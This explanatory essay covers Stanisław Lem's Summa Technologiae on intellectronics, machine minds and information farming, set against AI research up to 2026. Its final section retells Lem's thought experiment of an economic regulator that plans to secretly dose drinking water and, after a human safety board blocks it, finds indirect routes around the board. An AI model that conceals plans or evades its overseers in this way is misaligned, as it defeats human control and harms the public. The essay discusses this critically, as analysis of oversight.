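# Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae on intellectronics and machine minds that surpass humans

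## What is Summa Technologiae, and why did Lem think science would need machine minds?

*Summa Technologiae* (1964) is a book about the long-term future of technology by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), whom English-speaking readers know best for his novel *Solaris*. It is a work of philosophy and forecasting in which Lem argues much as a novelist would, through invented machines and imaginary conversations. The title plays on the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century survey of Christian doctrine. Lem wanted a secular counterpart, and his official website, Lem.pl, presents the book as a rival to Aquinas's in its universal scope. Joanna Zylinska's complete English translation came out in 2013.

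Lem opens with the problem of forecasting, compares biological with technical evolution, and asks why astronomers hear nothing from other civilizations. The later chapters cover the limits of engineering, artificial realities, the growing of knowledge and the redesign of the human body. Chapter 4, "Intelectronics", comes between them. Intellectronics (the more common spelling) is Lem's name for the technology of artificial intelligence and of amplifying human intelligence. He considered this chapter's forecasts far safer than his guesses about aliens, because they start from well-researched facts about how science grows.

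### The vocabulary of cybernetics

Lem borrowed his terms from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The field dated from the 1940s and, as Lem notes, was about twenty years old when he wrote. The term he uses most is homeostat, a system that keeps its essential variables within limits while its surroundings change, as a mammal keeps its body temperature steady through a cold night. In the opening chapter, "Dilemmas", Lem lists shells, legs, fangs and warm blood as devices that evolution produced to maintain this stability. He then adds technology, since people use their machines as organs. On this view, a society is also a homeostat and can lose its balance as an organism can.

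A homeostat is kept in balance by a regulator, which may be part of the system, like the brain, or a machine attached to it. In a note to chapter 5, Lem says that only a regulator with great variability of its own can cope with a very complex environment. Complexity is therefore something the environment makes necessary, not a merit in itself. A good regulator ignores most of what it could measure, as a brain works without tracking its individual atoms.

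Lem also relies on the idea of a black box, a device that people can use knowing only which outputs follow which inputs. His most familiar example is the human body, which people control without knowing how their nerves and muscles carry out their commands.

### The information barrier

Lem begins Chapter 4 by writing that the number of scientific journals has doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century. In a note he cites *Science Since Babylon* (1961) by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, and he follows Price closely. *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) quotes Price's remark that the "births" of new discoveries are proportional to the existing "population", and Lem uses both words. Three centuries of such growth make twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase, which is close to the figure Price (1965) gave for the growth of science over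 the period. Lem observes that bacteria grow this way only briefly, until their environment stops them, and he sees no reason why science should be exempt.

Lem backs the statistics with an argument from information theory. Any channel can carry only so much information. Science is the channel through which a civilization learns about the world and itself, and its capacity depends on how many people work in it. A society can increase that capacity by training more scientists, which amounts to connecting more channels in parallel. But the new scientists also produce new information, so the load grows with the capacity and the society must recruit again. Once there is no one left to recruit, science cannot absorb the information that reaches it. Lem calls this point the information barrier, or the "megabyte bomb".

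Lem worried more about a shortage of knowledge than a shortage of fuel. The universe has enough energy, but a civilization must learn to use each new source before the old one runs out. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, he argues, people probably would not have reached atomic power in the middle of the twentieth, because developing it took so much energy.

Lem expected the growth curve to bend within thirty to seventy years of 1964, or between 1994 and 2034. His growth figures do not fit together well. He puts the number of journals at 100,000 and expects a million in the year 2000 if the pace holds. At one doubling every fifteen years, however, there would be only about 530,000 journals by 2000, and the number would reach a million around 2014.

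Lem also writes that at the current pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Price made a similar point in a joke, quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*, that another hundredfold growth would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. But Lem says the number of scientists doubles every ten years, which would multiply it by thirty-two in fifty years. His projection would therefore require one person in thirty-two to have already been a scientist in 1964, or about a hundred million people, many times the real number.

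More important for the argument, Lem says the number of discoveries doubles only every thirty years, while the number of scientists doubles every ten. The table shows both growing from a starting value of 1.

| Years | Scientists | Discoveries | Discoveries per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 64 | 4 | 0.06 |

Output per scientist falls to a quarter in thirty years. Discoveries grow as the cube root of the number of scientists, so a society that wants twice as many discoveries must employ eight times as many scientists. The trouble therefore starts well before society runs out of people to recruit.

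Once science runs short of recruits, somebody must decide which research to drop. Lem doubts that anyone can decide well, because useful technology has mostly come from research with no practical aim. He compares science to a lottery with a million tickets, a thousand of them winners. A group that buys every ticket gets every prize, but a group that buys half may get none. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. If the winners are scattered at random, half the tickets will include about five hundred of them, and the chance of missing all thousand is roughly one in 2 to the power of 1,000. Lem's worry makes sense only if a few prizes are worth far more than the rest, or if the winners are concentrated in fields that planners neglect. Both are plausible in science, but the lottery comparison gives no evidence for either.

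### The Big Game

Lem treats the crisis as a game of strategy, the "Big Game", between Civilization and Nature. A civilization at the barrier can win, draw or lose.

In Lem's losing scenario, a civilization runs short of researchers and has to specialize in a few fields, and then in fewer. One such civilization might learn to survive disturbances of its star but remain helpless against epidemics. Another might stop studying its own history and so lose the memory of its past. Because the sciences depend on one another, cuts in physics also damage the chemistry and medicine that the planners meant to protect. Early choices become harder to reverse over time, and the society may have to restrict births or the choice of profession. Lem pictures rises and falls over hundreds of years rather than a sudden collapse.

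In a draw, the civilization stops trying to take in everything and encloses itself in an artificial world, a move Lem calls "encystment". It already has enough energy for millions of years and enough control over nature to be safe, and it can keep growing inside that world on information it produces itself. Observers elsewhere in the universe would notice nothing. In a note to chapter 3, Lem names this isolation as the most likely reason astronomers see no sign of other civilizations.

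Winning would require channels of any capacity, however large. Lem rejects building an army of artificial scientists as a way to win, because it would leave the structure of science unchanged. Synthetic researchers would join human ones in the same research effort, and their number couldn't grow forever. We can use Lem's own figures to estimate how little they would help. Even with a thousand artificial researchers for each human one, demand for researchers would catch up in about a century if it doubled every ten years. And if discoveries kept growing as the cube root of the workforce, a thousand times as many researchers would make only ten times as many discoveries. For a win, Lem looks instead to machines that amplify intelligence until they surpass scientists, or to a way of farming information directly from nature.

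### The forecast against later evidence

The number of journals never came near a million. Mabe (2003) estimated in *The growth and number of journals* that at least 10,000 were being published, and thought this figure almost certainly too low. *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* gives more than 23,000 for 2006, including the social sciences and humanities, which is less than a quarter of the number Lem started from. Much of the gap probably arose because Lem misread Price's graph as a count of journals still being published. Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* points out that the graph shows all journals founded by a given date, whether or not they survived.

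The supply of people did not run out either. Mabe cites UNESCO surveys that put the world's researchers at five to six million, fewer than one person in a thousand. Even at Lem's rate, it would take another century to enrol everyone. Pendlebury recalls in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price knew the growth he had measured could not last. In Price's joke about the dogs, research also ends up costing twice as much money as there is. Growth has to slow at some point, but budgets are a more likely cause than a shortage of people, because a society would refuse to pay for more researchers long before it ran out of recruits.

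Lem's claim about falling returns has held up much better. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the number of American researchers with the economic growth their ideas produced. They found that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, while Lem's figures imply every fifteen. The agreement is partly luck, since the economists measured growth and Lem counted discoveries, but both sets of figures show a decline at roughly the same rate.

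AI systems began doing research while there were still plenty of human researchers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. It did none of the work with full autonomy. Claude models also did the rating, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution, and an outside check by the evaluation group METR has not removed the doubt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence allowed several readings, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

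Mathematics offers a clearer case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the hundred open problems that mathematicians discuss most as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 together. In October, the AI company OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given its model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the release presents 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing. At this speed, mathematics has no shortage of people to find proofs.

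There may be too few people to read those 372 papers. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects their new ideas to bear fruit if and when the relevant mathematicians understand them, unless people hand the understanding over to AI as well. Human review of code has also become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Lem made a similar point about artificial scientists. They widen one part of the channel, and the information piles up at the next narrow part, where a person has to take it in.

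Mathematics may also be nearing a shortage of open questions, which Lem placed very far off. At the information barrier there are more questions than people to study them, but in a note Lem calls it risky to assume that questions will multiply without end. He writes that knowledge may reach a "cognitive peak", after which fewer and fewer questions remain open, though perhaps only for civilizations more than a hundred billion years old. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that people are now mining good open problems as a non-renewable resource, and that such problems may become scarce. How far this applies to the laboratory sciences is uncertain, because experiments take time no matter who designs them.

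The AI systems of 2026 also don't fit neatly into either of Lem's categories, artificial scientists and machines that outgrow science. They prove theorems that people had already stated, as artificial scientists would. But djbinder calls them superhuman at solving open problems, and if so, they are already more than artificial scientists.

### The kind of mind Lem meant

In the section "Scientific Myths", Lem rejects the idea that an "artificial scientist" would resemble a person. He says cybernetics has inherited the medieval myth of the homunculus, the artificial man, which he compares to the alchemists' dream of gold. Physicists can now turn mercury into gold, but they don't, because the methods that made it possible also led to nuclear energy, which matters more. Similarly, Lem thinks engineers will one day be able to copy a living brain exactly, but "no one is going to do it" because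 nobody needs artificial people. He instead expects a technology of systems of any degree of complexity, which may develop something like a personality, though one very unlike a human being's.

The weakness in Lem's argument is that it relies on need as the reason to build machine minds. People also build things out of curiosity, vanity and loneliness, as Lem the novelist knew well.

Lem thinks a machine's inner life doesn't matter to the engineer, who asks only whether the machine works. Consciousness could therefore appear by accident in some class of machines. But it would matter to anyone who had to scrap one. In "The Ghost in the Machine" Lem imagines a gramophone playing a recorded plea for its life, and asks how anyone could tell it from a machine that meant what it said. His answer is to talk to it, as in the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, in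 which a questioner tries to tell from the answers alone whether a person or a machine is replying. Lem treats success in the game as a sign of consciousness, which is more than Turing claimed for it.

Lem then raises the obvious difficulty himself. A gramophone the size of a planet, or of the universe, might pass the test with a hundred trillion recorded answers, far more than anyone gives in a lifetime. It would understand nothing, since the sound of each question would merely set off the matching record. Lem thinks a good questioner would catch it by telling it a joke, letting it laugh, and later asking it to repeat the joke in its own words. To prepare for that, the designer would have to record whole conversations in advance, and Lem doubts that the solar system could hold the tapes. If a speaker has just a thousand things to say at each turn, five turns make a thousand trillion different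 conversations, ten times as many as the machine has records.

Stung, the designer starts to improve the machine. He gives it a memory of what people have said to it, then the ability to recognize the same question in different wordings, and then the ability to reason by deduction and induction. He ends up with an ordinary thinking machine.

The cosmic gramophone is therefore not a practical threat, but it remains a philosophical one, because a machine that nobody can build may still show that the right behaviour and an inner life are different things. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in 1981 with a very similar device, which stored every sensible conversation of a given length, and concluded that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence.

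Lem is more interested in the path between the two machines. Suppose the designer put each model in a museum and built the next from scratch, until ten thousand stood in a row. Model 7,852 laughs at a joke but can say only that it was funny. Model 9,973 can explain why. Consciousness cannot begin between them, since plenty of people laugh at jokes they can't explain, and no other place in the row seems a better starting point. Lem concludes that the first model has no consciousness, the last has it fully, and those between have more and more. He thinks it equally pointless to ask where in space a machine's consciousness is. If engineers put its blocks in Moscow, Paris, Melbourne and Yokohama and joined them by telephone wires, the machine would have one mind, which would be in all of those cities to some degree and yet in none of them.

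The museum is an old kind of puzzle, like the question of how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald. Two conditions can really differ even if the border between them is blurred, but the museum doesn't show that its row of models ever crosses that border. Lem says "we have to assume" that the ten-thousandth model is conscious, and a reader who doubted that the gramophone was conscious may doubt that model too.

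## How could people make a mind cleverer than themselves, or breed knowledge without one?

### Ashby's amplifier

Lem took the idea of a machine that amplifies intelligence from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics. Ashby proposed it in 1956, in the paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" and on the last pages of his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which Lem cites. In the textbook, Ashby treats solving a problem as selecting one item from a set. Someone filling in a word puzzle selects one arrangement of letters from all possible ones, and a child who names an object in an intelligence test selects one word from all words. Ashby writes that if a black box kept giving correct answers to difficult problems, we could hardly deny that it showed the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence.

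Ashby argued that people can amplify selection much as a crane amplifies force. The crane's driver only moves a lever, and coal supplies the power to lift the load. An amplifier of selection must likewise get most of its selection from somewhere other than its user. Suppose a man must correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between up and down, or one bit, so a year's work comes to 36,500 bits. If he can make a thermostat with 1,000 bits' worth of choices, he gets out about thirty-six times what he put in over a year. The thermostat gets the rest by measuring the water's temperature. Ashby thought that brains grow in this way too, since genes build a few basic regulators and these build a much larger one in the cortex, with the help of the environment and of chance. He asked whether people could go one step further and make a regulator of much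 more than human capacity.

The amplifier also needs something to select from. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a news report on the 1956 paper, quotes Ashby's remark that any random sequence, if long enough, "will contain all the answers". The difficulty is finding them, and Ashby had a partial solution. He imagined searching for one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 in the visible universe. A device that tested a million atoms a second would never finish. But a searcher who could ask which half of the universe held the atom, then which half of that half, and so on at one step a second, would find it in just over four minutes. This method requires a test that rules out half the remaining options at each step. Asking about location does that for an atom, but nobody knows of such a test for scientific theories in general.

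### An IQ of 10,000

In the section "The Intelligence Amplifier", Lem observes that people differ about as little in intelligence as in physical strength. He puts the average IQ at 100 to 110 and the very rare maximum at 180 to 190. Industrial machines make a worker about a hundred times as powerful, so he reckons an equally good amplifier of thought would have an IQ of 10,000.

An IQ of 10,000 has no clear meaning. An IQ score shows where a person ranks within a population, and test designers set the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. A score of 10,000 would be (10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660 standard deviations above the mean. The highest scorer among eight billion people should be only a little over six above it, at an IQ of about 195, so there would be nobody to rank the machine against. Multiplying IQs makes no sense either, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.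 Older tests divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, but by that definition a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have a mental age of 1,000.

Ashby measures selection in bits, on a scale that starts from zero, so a hundredfold increase is meaningful. A person who can pick the right one of a thousand options selects about ten bits, and a machine with a hundred times that power could pick the right one of 2^1000. But Lem doesn't need the hundredfold figure, only the weaker claim that human intelligence is not the highest possible. He gives a better reason for that claim in "Doubts and Antinomies" than the comparison with cranes. Evolution formed the human brain about a million years ago to meet a fairly small number of requirements, and the ability to do science was not among them. It would be surprising if the result happened to be the best that nature allows.

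### The design paradox

Lem argues that an engineer could build a machine cleverer than himself without starting from a theory, by treating the machine as a black box and judging it by its results. If he wrote its program in advance, the program would limit its intelligence, and the task would seem like lifting oneself by the hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to one's feet. Lem calls this apparent impossibility an illusion because it assumes that the builder needs a theory before he starts.

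Lem concedes too much to the paradox. A programmer can write rules without being able to work out all their consequences, so a program can outdo its author. Lem could have used chess as an example, since he reports that chess programs already played at an average level and admits that he did not. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran largely on rules that people had written, and none of those people could have beaten Kasparov. But the programmer needs a task whose rules somebody can state. Lem's method matters for tasks whose rules nobody can state, such as recognizing a friend's face.

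He illustrates it with a man who wants to jump over a ditch. A conventional engineer would first measure gravity, the strength of his muscles and the workings of his cerebellum. The cybernetic engineer simply jumps, and if he lands on the other side he has solved the problem. In Lem's view the jumper's brain does the necessary mathematics without words, but different parts of the brain handle symbols and control the jump, so he can't write the mathematics down. Lem wanted the amplifier to work in the same "naïve" way, turning problems into solutions without putting anything into words or formulas.

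A stranger example is a colony of ciliates, single-celled animals that swim with tiny hairs. Experimenters had fed the colony powdered iron and influenced its movements with a magnet. The magnetic field was the input and the swimming was the output, so the experimenters had a working system made of parts that no one could have drawn a plan of. Lem also suggests certain colloids (mixtures with fine particles spread through them), or solutions in which an electric current deposits material that then changes the current. He refers to the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask, and admits that the trials had led to no breakthrough and that many cyberneticists disliked the approach. His last example is the brain, which everyone uses and nobody fully understands.

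These examples prove that people can use things they do not understand, but not that they can build something useful without understanding it. The jumper owes his skill to evolution and practice, and the ciliates solve no problem when the magnet moves them. A builder without a theory needs a way to tell a slightly better machine from a slightly worse one, and a way to use that comparison to improve the machine. Lem sees at least part of this difficulty, writing that nature needed billions of years of trial and error and that engineers cannot wait that long. But he offers only a list of places to look, including biochemistry, living cells and the molecular engineering of solids, and his conclusion that "we are halfway there" is very optimistic.

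### Perceptrons and Taube's doubts

The perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, could already learn by correcting itself. It joined a crude artificial retina to randomly connected elements that imitated neurons, and a fairly simple learning rule adjusted it until it could tell letters or digits apart. Lem noted that perceptrons could not recognize faces or read texts, but he called them an important step. He liked that they worked only "more or less". Animals had to act on incomplete information long before any used formal logic, so he thought approximate devices were a better model of the brain than strictly logical ones.

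Lem does not seem to have connected perceptrons with the intelligence amplifier. He expected perceptrons to read problems into digital computers so that operators would not have to translate them, and thought they might help explain intuition. He never suggests training a very large perceptron until it surpasses its makers.

The American information scientist Mortimer Taube had dismissed the whole field in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). In the passages that Lem quotes, Taube complains that researchers describe a program somebody could write and then speak as if the machine existed, and he counts the perceptron among these imaginary machines. He also finds their reasoning circular because they build a machine to imitate a brain they can't describe, declare its features to be like the brain's, and then conclude that it behaves like a brain.

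Lem answers the first complaint by pointing out that perceptrons and chess programs now existed. He concedes more to the second, because a machine and a person can reach the same result by different processes, so we learn little about human psychology from a machine that succeeds.

Taube also thought that machines could not imitate intuition. Lem counters with the work of the Russian psychologist Tikhomirov, who recorded the eye movements of chess players (in a 1966 article, so Lem must have added this passage after the first edition). Players scanned a small part of the board after an expected move and much more of it after a surprising one. Before some sudden ideas, a player's eyes moved very fast for a short time, though he did not yet know that an idea was coming. Lem infers that inspiration is the end of a search that the player did not notice. The experiment supports this inference,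 but it doesn't show that a machine could run the same search. Lem himself says that people still beat computers that calculated about a million times faster, because people saw the position as a whole.

### Selecting and creating

Lem's most serious reservation is about Ashby's amplifier itself. It would help someone choose between known paths, but a scientist must often guess that a path exists at all, as the first quantum physicists did. Lem therefore wanted a "gnostic machine" that would create theories. It would find what a whole class of phenomena has in common and handle many more variables than human theories do. He thought a theory of society would need this, because physicists can study atoms without studying solid bodies, but in a society either a single person or a mass of people may decide what happens next.

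Ashby could reply that every theory is a string of symbols, so anyone who writes one has selected it from all the possible strings. Lem knew this argument and plays with it in chapter 7, where he imagines that the air molecules in his room, read as binary code, spell out the scientific truths of the year 5000 along with billions of meaningless messages. Creation is therefore logically a kind of selection, but Lem is still right in practice. A selector needs a set of candidates small enough to search and a test that separates good from bad, and most of the work in science goes into finding these.

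Lem also doubted that people could read a gnostic machine's theories. They would have to learn a new language for each one, and the equations might be too long for anyone to keep in mind. The machine could simplify a theory, but every simpler version would lose some of the content and still be too hard. He recalled the tale of a king who wanted knowledge. A sage brought him a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, but even those were too much for the king.

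### Trained neural networks

Today's neural networks descend from the perceptron, and engineers make them much as Lem advised. They choose the layout of the network and a measure of error. A program then runs examples through the network, calculates how each of the network's internal numbers (there may be billions) contributed to the error, and changes each one slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds the network can do the task, although nobody has written down how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that we specify how models learn but not what they learn. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) says that Claude's developers do not understand how it does most of what it does.

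Lem was right, then, that people could build capable machines without a theory of how they work. The ciliates had no way to tell better from worse or to know which way to change, and the measure of error provides both.

Lem was wrong about the likely material. Neural networks run on digital chips, and nothing comparable has come of colloids or cell cultures. Networks are also hard to understand for a different reason. No one could describe even a single ciliate completely, whereas each step in a network is arithmetic that a schoolchild could check, and only the whole is hard to understand. The learning rule is an algorithm, and so is the trained network, though it is far too long to mean anything to a reader. This contradicts Lem's claim in "The Black Box" that a black box must lack an algorithm. Language models don't avoid words either, since they learn from text and answer in text.

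Lem expected that nobody would know how the box worked, mainly because nobody would need to. But researchers in the field of interpretability now try to find out how AI models work, largely for safety. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude writes a rhyming line, it chooses the last word first and then builds the line towards it. In one mathematical example, it began with the final number and then produced steps that led there, so the steps explain little about how it reached the answer.

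Barez and colleagues report that many of these networks' behaviours remain unexplained. Methods that need little computing, such as probes, which test whether a network's activity contains particular information, give only a coarse view. Finer methods trace circuits, the internal steps behind a particular output, but need too much computing to use on the largest models. One of them can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion internal numbers, and the leading models have far more. Some methods study a simpler stand-in that imitates the original network. The stand-in may reach the same output by another route, so the original could still be deceptive even if a search finds no deception in the stand-in.

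Even a correct circuit may be hard to read. *ADAG* (2026) notes that much work remains after researchers have found and verified a circuit. It presents a system that describes circuits automatically, using another language model for part of this work. In 2026 researchers can therefore read selected mechanisms, but not a leading model as a whole.

### Information farming

In chapter 7, "The Creation of Worlds", Lem looks for a way to automate science without any brain, human or electronic. He thinks the brain is a poor model for this because deliberate thought can handle only a few variables, and he compares formal mathematics to a fence that a blind person holds on to while walking. A skier in a slalom controls far more variables than a mathematician at work, but does so without thinking.

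Lem gives figures to show how quickly the difficulty grows. A computer that performs a million operations a second can deal with five variables in two hours, but six would occupy thirty thousand such computers for several decades. Lem says the computer goes through all the values of the variables, which cannot be right, because one more variable would not add nearly so much work. The figures do fit a search through every possible rule that connects yes-or-no variables. Five of these have 32 combinations of values, and a rule can assign yes or no to each, which makes 2^32 rules, or about four billion. Six variables allow 2^64 rules, about four billion times as many, so checking theories one by one becomes hopeless with only a few variables.

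Lem uses a children's game to explain how evolution gathers information without a mind. Each child gets a packet containing a cape in some shade of grey and a set of instructions. The child puts on the cape and runs down a corridor with dark grey walls while a marksman outside the window shoots peas. Anyone he hits is out, and the others pass their packets on to the next group. After some rounds most of the remaining capes are dark grey, so the packets contain information about the walls, though nobody has studied them. Some children also learn to run bent low, but they can't put that in the packet. Now and then a factory error produces a spotted cape. Its wearer rarely gets through, but if someone covers the walls with spotted paper, the spotted capes take over. The packets represent genes, the factory errors mutations and the corridor the environment.

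Lem asks whether theories could grow in this way. He says a chemist who tried to write out an animal's development from an egg in chemical formulas would run out of room on the surface of the Earth, yet anyone who wants the animal only has to fertilize the egg. On the farm, the molecules that best represent some part of the world would survive, whereas in nature the organisms best adapted to it survive.

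Scientists would first choose a phenomenon and the variables that matter in it. Chemists would then supply several trillion large molecules that grow by taking up material from the surrounding liquid, and whose growth parallels changes in the phenomenon. These molecules pass through a series of containers that Lem calls sieves. Instruments connect each sieve to the phenomenon, and the sieve produces tiny specks whose structure records the phenomenon's current state. A molecule that has grown into the matching structure locks on to a speck, much as an antibody binds to its target, and moves on to the next sieve. The farm discards the rest. The connection to the phenomenon is essential because without it the sieves would select molecules that represent only themselves, like round stones that pass through a barrier with round holes in a riverbed.

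The molecules that pass every sieve have predicted only one phenomenon, so they do not yet amount to a theory. The farm repeats the process for every phenomenon of the same class, of which Lem imagines seven hundred million. It then grows a second generation, whose task is to predict how the first-generation molecules develop while leaving out some of the variables. The sieves remove molecules that go wrong because they leave out something important. Those that remain have kept only what the whole class has in common, which is what Lem means by a theory. Selection continues until they all have practically the same structure, and the theory is then finished. Later generations could combine theories into more general ones.

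The product would be a molecule that makes predictions. For example, no general formula gives the motion of five bodies under one another's gravity, so people would let the molecule for five bodies develop and read off the bodies' positions. Lem says that people could translate the results into a language they understand, but in the next section, "Linguistic Engineering", he expects science to produce predictions "stripped of 'explanations'". Both can be true if people can read the prediction but not the reason for it, as is roughly the case for people who use trained neural networks today.

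### Problems with the farm

The molecules are the weakest part of the proposal. Ashby wanted to start from every possibility and filter, while Lem starts from a smaller variety that already develops in the right direction. But to make a molecule that grows the way an epidemic spreads, a chemist would already need to know a good deal about how epidemics spread, which is what the farm is supposed to discover. Lem admits that he doesn't know how to build the molecules or where to find the material, and compares himself to a master who taught dragon-fighting to a pupil who could never find a dragon. Neural networks largely avoid this problem, because one kind of network can learn from many kinds of data.

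With so many candidates, some useless molecules will pass the sieves by luck. If each sieve lets through one in ten by chance, about one in a trillion will survive twelve sieves. More sieves would remove it, but each must wait for the phenomenon to reach its next state, which could take years for an economy and far longer for a star. Old records could replace the wait only if someone had measured the right things. Even a molecule that has passed every test may fail when conditions change.

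Lem raises an objection in a long note to the chapter. Because the farm is mindless, it would produce a way to travel between galaxies and a way to dye Jupiter's clouds golden with no sign of which matters more. People would have to keep steering the selection. If they stopped, he writes, the "megabyte bomb" would become a gigabyte one. He pictures a Neolithic farm that supplies its owners with atomic technology and radio astronomy. Lem meant the farm to overcome science's shortage of people, but by his own account it would still need people to sort its results.

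## Could people stay in control of machines they cannot follow?

Lem worries about a machine that does its job in a society so complicated that nobody can judge the results. He does not expect machines to rise against people. In "Scientific Myths" he treats the revolt of the thinking machines as an old satanic myth, and writes that "no Intelligence Amplifier will turn into an Electronic Antichrist". People who fear a revolt picture the machine as a person, but a regulator, he writes later in the chapter, has no egoism or desire for power. He reaches this concern about judging results through several cases, and gives the machine more to manage in each.

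### The steel mill

The first case comes from Stafford Beer, a British cyberneticist (Lem took him for an American) who wanted to run companies on the principles of a living organism. In Beer's steel mill, a "brain" would keep production steady despite changes in the supply of ore, coal and labour or in the demand for steel. If something pushed the mill out of balance, the brain would reorganize the mill until the balance returned.

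In "The Morality of Homeostats", Lem reports that some experts found the steel mill lacking in "religion". An organism's only standard of value is its own survival, and it will destroy other organisms to survive. May the mill then "devour" its competitors? Should it aim for output or for profit? If the world stops needing steel, should the mill turn itself into a plastics factory, and why plastics rather than something else?

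Beer left such questions to a board of owners above the brain. Lem thinks this only appears to solve the problem. A brain told to run the mill efficiently will dismiss workers and cut pay when that is more efficient, and those are moral decisions even with a board above it. If the brain has to refer each of them to a manager, the mill no longer regulates itself, but if the brain decides alone, it will affect people's lives in ways its designers never planned. It could even ruin a country's economy by running the mill so well that every rival goes bankrupt.

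Writing labour law into the program only partly helps. A box that allows for the workers' interests produces less efficiently than one that ignores them, and a box that must treat its own workers well may press harder on competitors or on steelmakers abroad. Lem adds that nobody can ask the box whom it is harming, because nobody knows its inner states. He overstates the difficulty, since managers can count dismissals without looking inside the box, and a law can forbid an outcome without mentioning the mechanism. But these measures miss harms that nobody thought to count, which are the subject of Lem's next cases.

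### The economic regulator

In "The Dangers of Electrocracy", Lem places one large black box above all the boxes that run individual firms. It learns from its mistakes, so it may lead the country through several terrible crises before it governs well. Suppose it eventually balances the economy, then calculates that population growth will lower the standard of living, perhaps next year or perhaps in thirty years. It also receives a report of a chemical, harmless to health, that cuts the number of days a woman can conceive from more than a hundred a year to several. It decides to put traces of the chemical in the drinking water. The plan must stay secret, because people who knew of it would drink from rivers and wells. Lem calls this kind of rule "cryptocracy".

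The designers can guard against this by programming the regulator to publish every planned change and giving a human advisory board a "safety brake". The board reads about the chemical and stops the plan.

The brake works because anyone can see what is wrong with the plan. Lem expects few cases to be so clear. Usually the board will not know whether to act, and if it acts too often, the country has no real regulation left. It is also uncertain whose interests the board would represent. Lem guesses that an American board of his day would have blocked free health care. Meanwhile, the regulator keeps searching for other plans. After the board has stopped it two or three times, it may try to make people marry later or to make small families financially advantageous, and then try something still more indirect.

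Lem's example is a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation. The mutation lowers fertility only when combined with a second mutation, caused by a remedy that prevents baldness in men. The regulator finds that births fall where people use the tooth medicine and reports this to the board. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals, which have not taken the baldness remedy, and find no effect on fertility. The regulator then promotes the medicine by every available means, and the birth rate drops.

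The rule about disclosure does not help here, because the machine has already reported the correlation it found and has no information about genes or mutations. Lem's regulator, which is "no electronic Satan", looks for statistical connections among millions of social facts and uses the ones that keep the economy in balance. He suggests that a hundred years later, the side effects of prosperity might include a short tail on every sixth child. They might also include a general fall in intelligence, since clever people make more trouble for a regulator.

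The details of the example are shaky. Both mutations are recessive, so their effect on births would take generations to appear, and the machine could hardly find the correlation before the damage had begun. The board had also received the warning and could have checked whether the link held among men who did not use the baldness remedy, but only if it had thought to consider baldness. A country with a thousand medicines in use has 499,500 pairs to test, and the second cause could just as well have been a food or a job.

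The case also weakens Lem's reassurance about revolt, because it shows that a machine can get around its overseers without being hostile to them. His regulator searches for anything that lowers the birth rate. The board blocks every method it recognizes as harmful, so any harmful method that gets through is one the board failed to recognize as such.

In "Cybernetics and Sociology" Lem concludes that people could hand the regulation of society to machines but should not. A society's goals change, so a regulator that served them at first may later work against them. People also want to know how their whole society works, but a regulator gives each part only the information it needs for its own task. And if a society treats something as untouchable, such as private property, force may be the only way to keep that society stable, which Lem compares to holding up a collapsing building with iron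 clamps. He would use black boxes to model society and to answer questions too complex for scientists alone, but he writes that the decision "should always remain in human hands".

### The Coordinator

The chapter's last section, "Doubts and Antinomies", undermines that conclusion. An antinomy is a pair of contradictory statements that both seem to follow from sound reasoning. Lem's antinomy is about whether machine thought can go beyond human capacity.

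Lem considers three answers to whether machines can become more intelligent than people. The first is that they can't, either because no system can be more intelligent than a human being or because only protein can think so well. Lem finds this very improbable, though he can't rule it out. The second is that machines will surpass people only as a mathematics teacher surpasses a class. Children can follow Euclid's geometry although they could not have invented it, and people would likewise always be able to see what the machines were doing and why. Lem rejects this answer. The third, which he is left with, is that machines will also produce things people cannot grasp at all.

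His reason is that people could not read a gnostic machine's theories, even in shortened form. A bacterium would divide hundreds of times before a person finished reading its full genetic text, because a cell uses the text far faster than a person can read it. If people cannot read a theory of society, they cannot tell whether to act on it.

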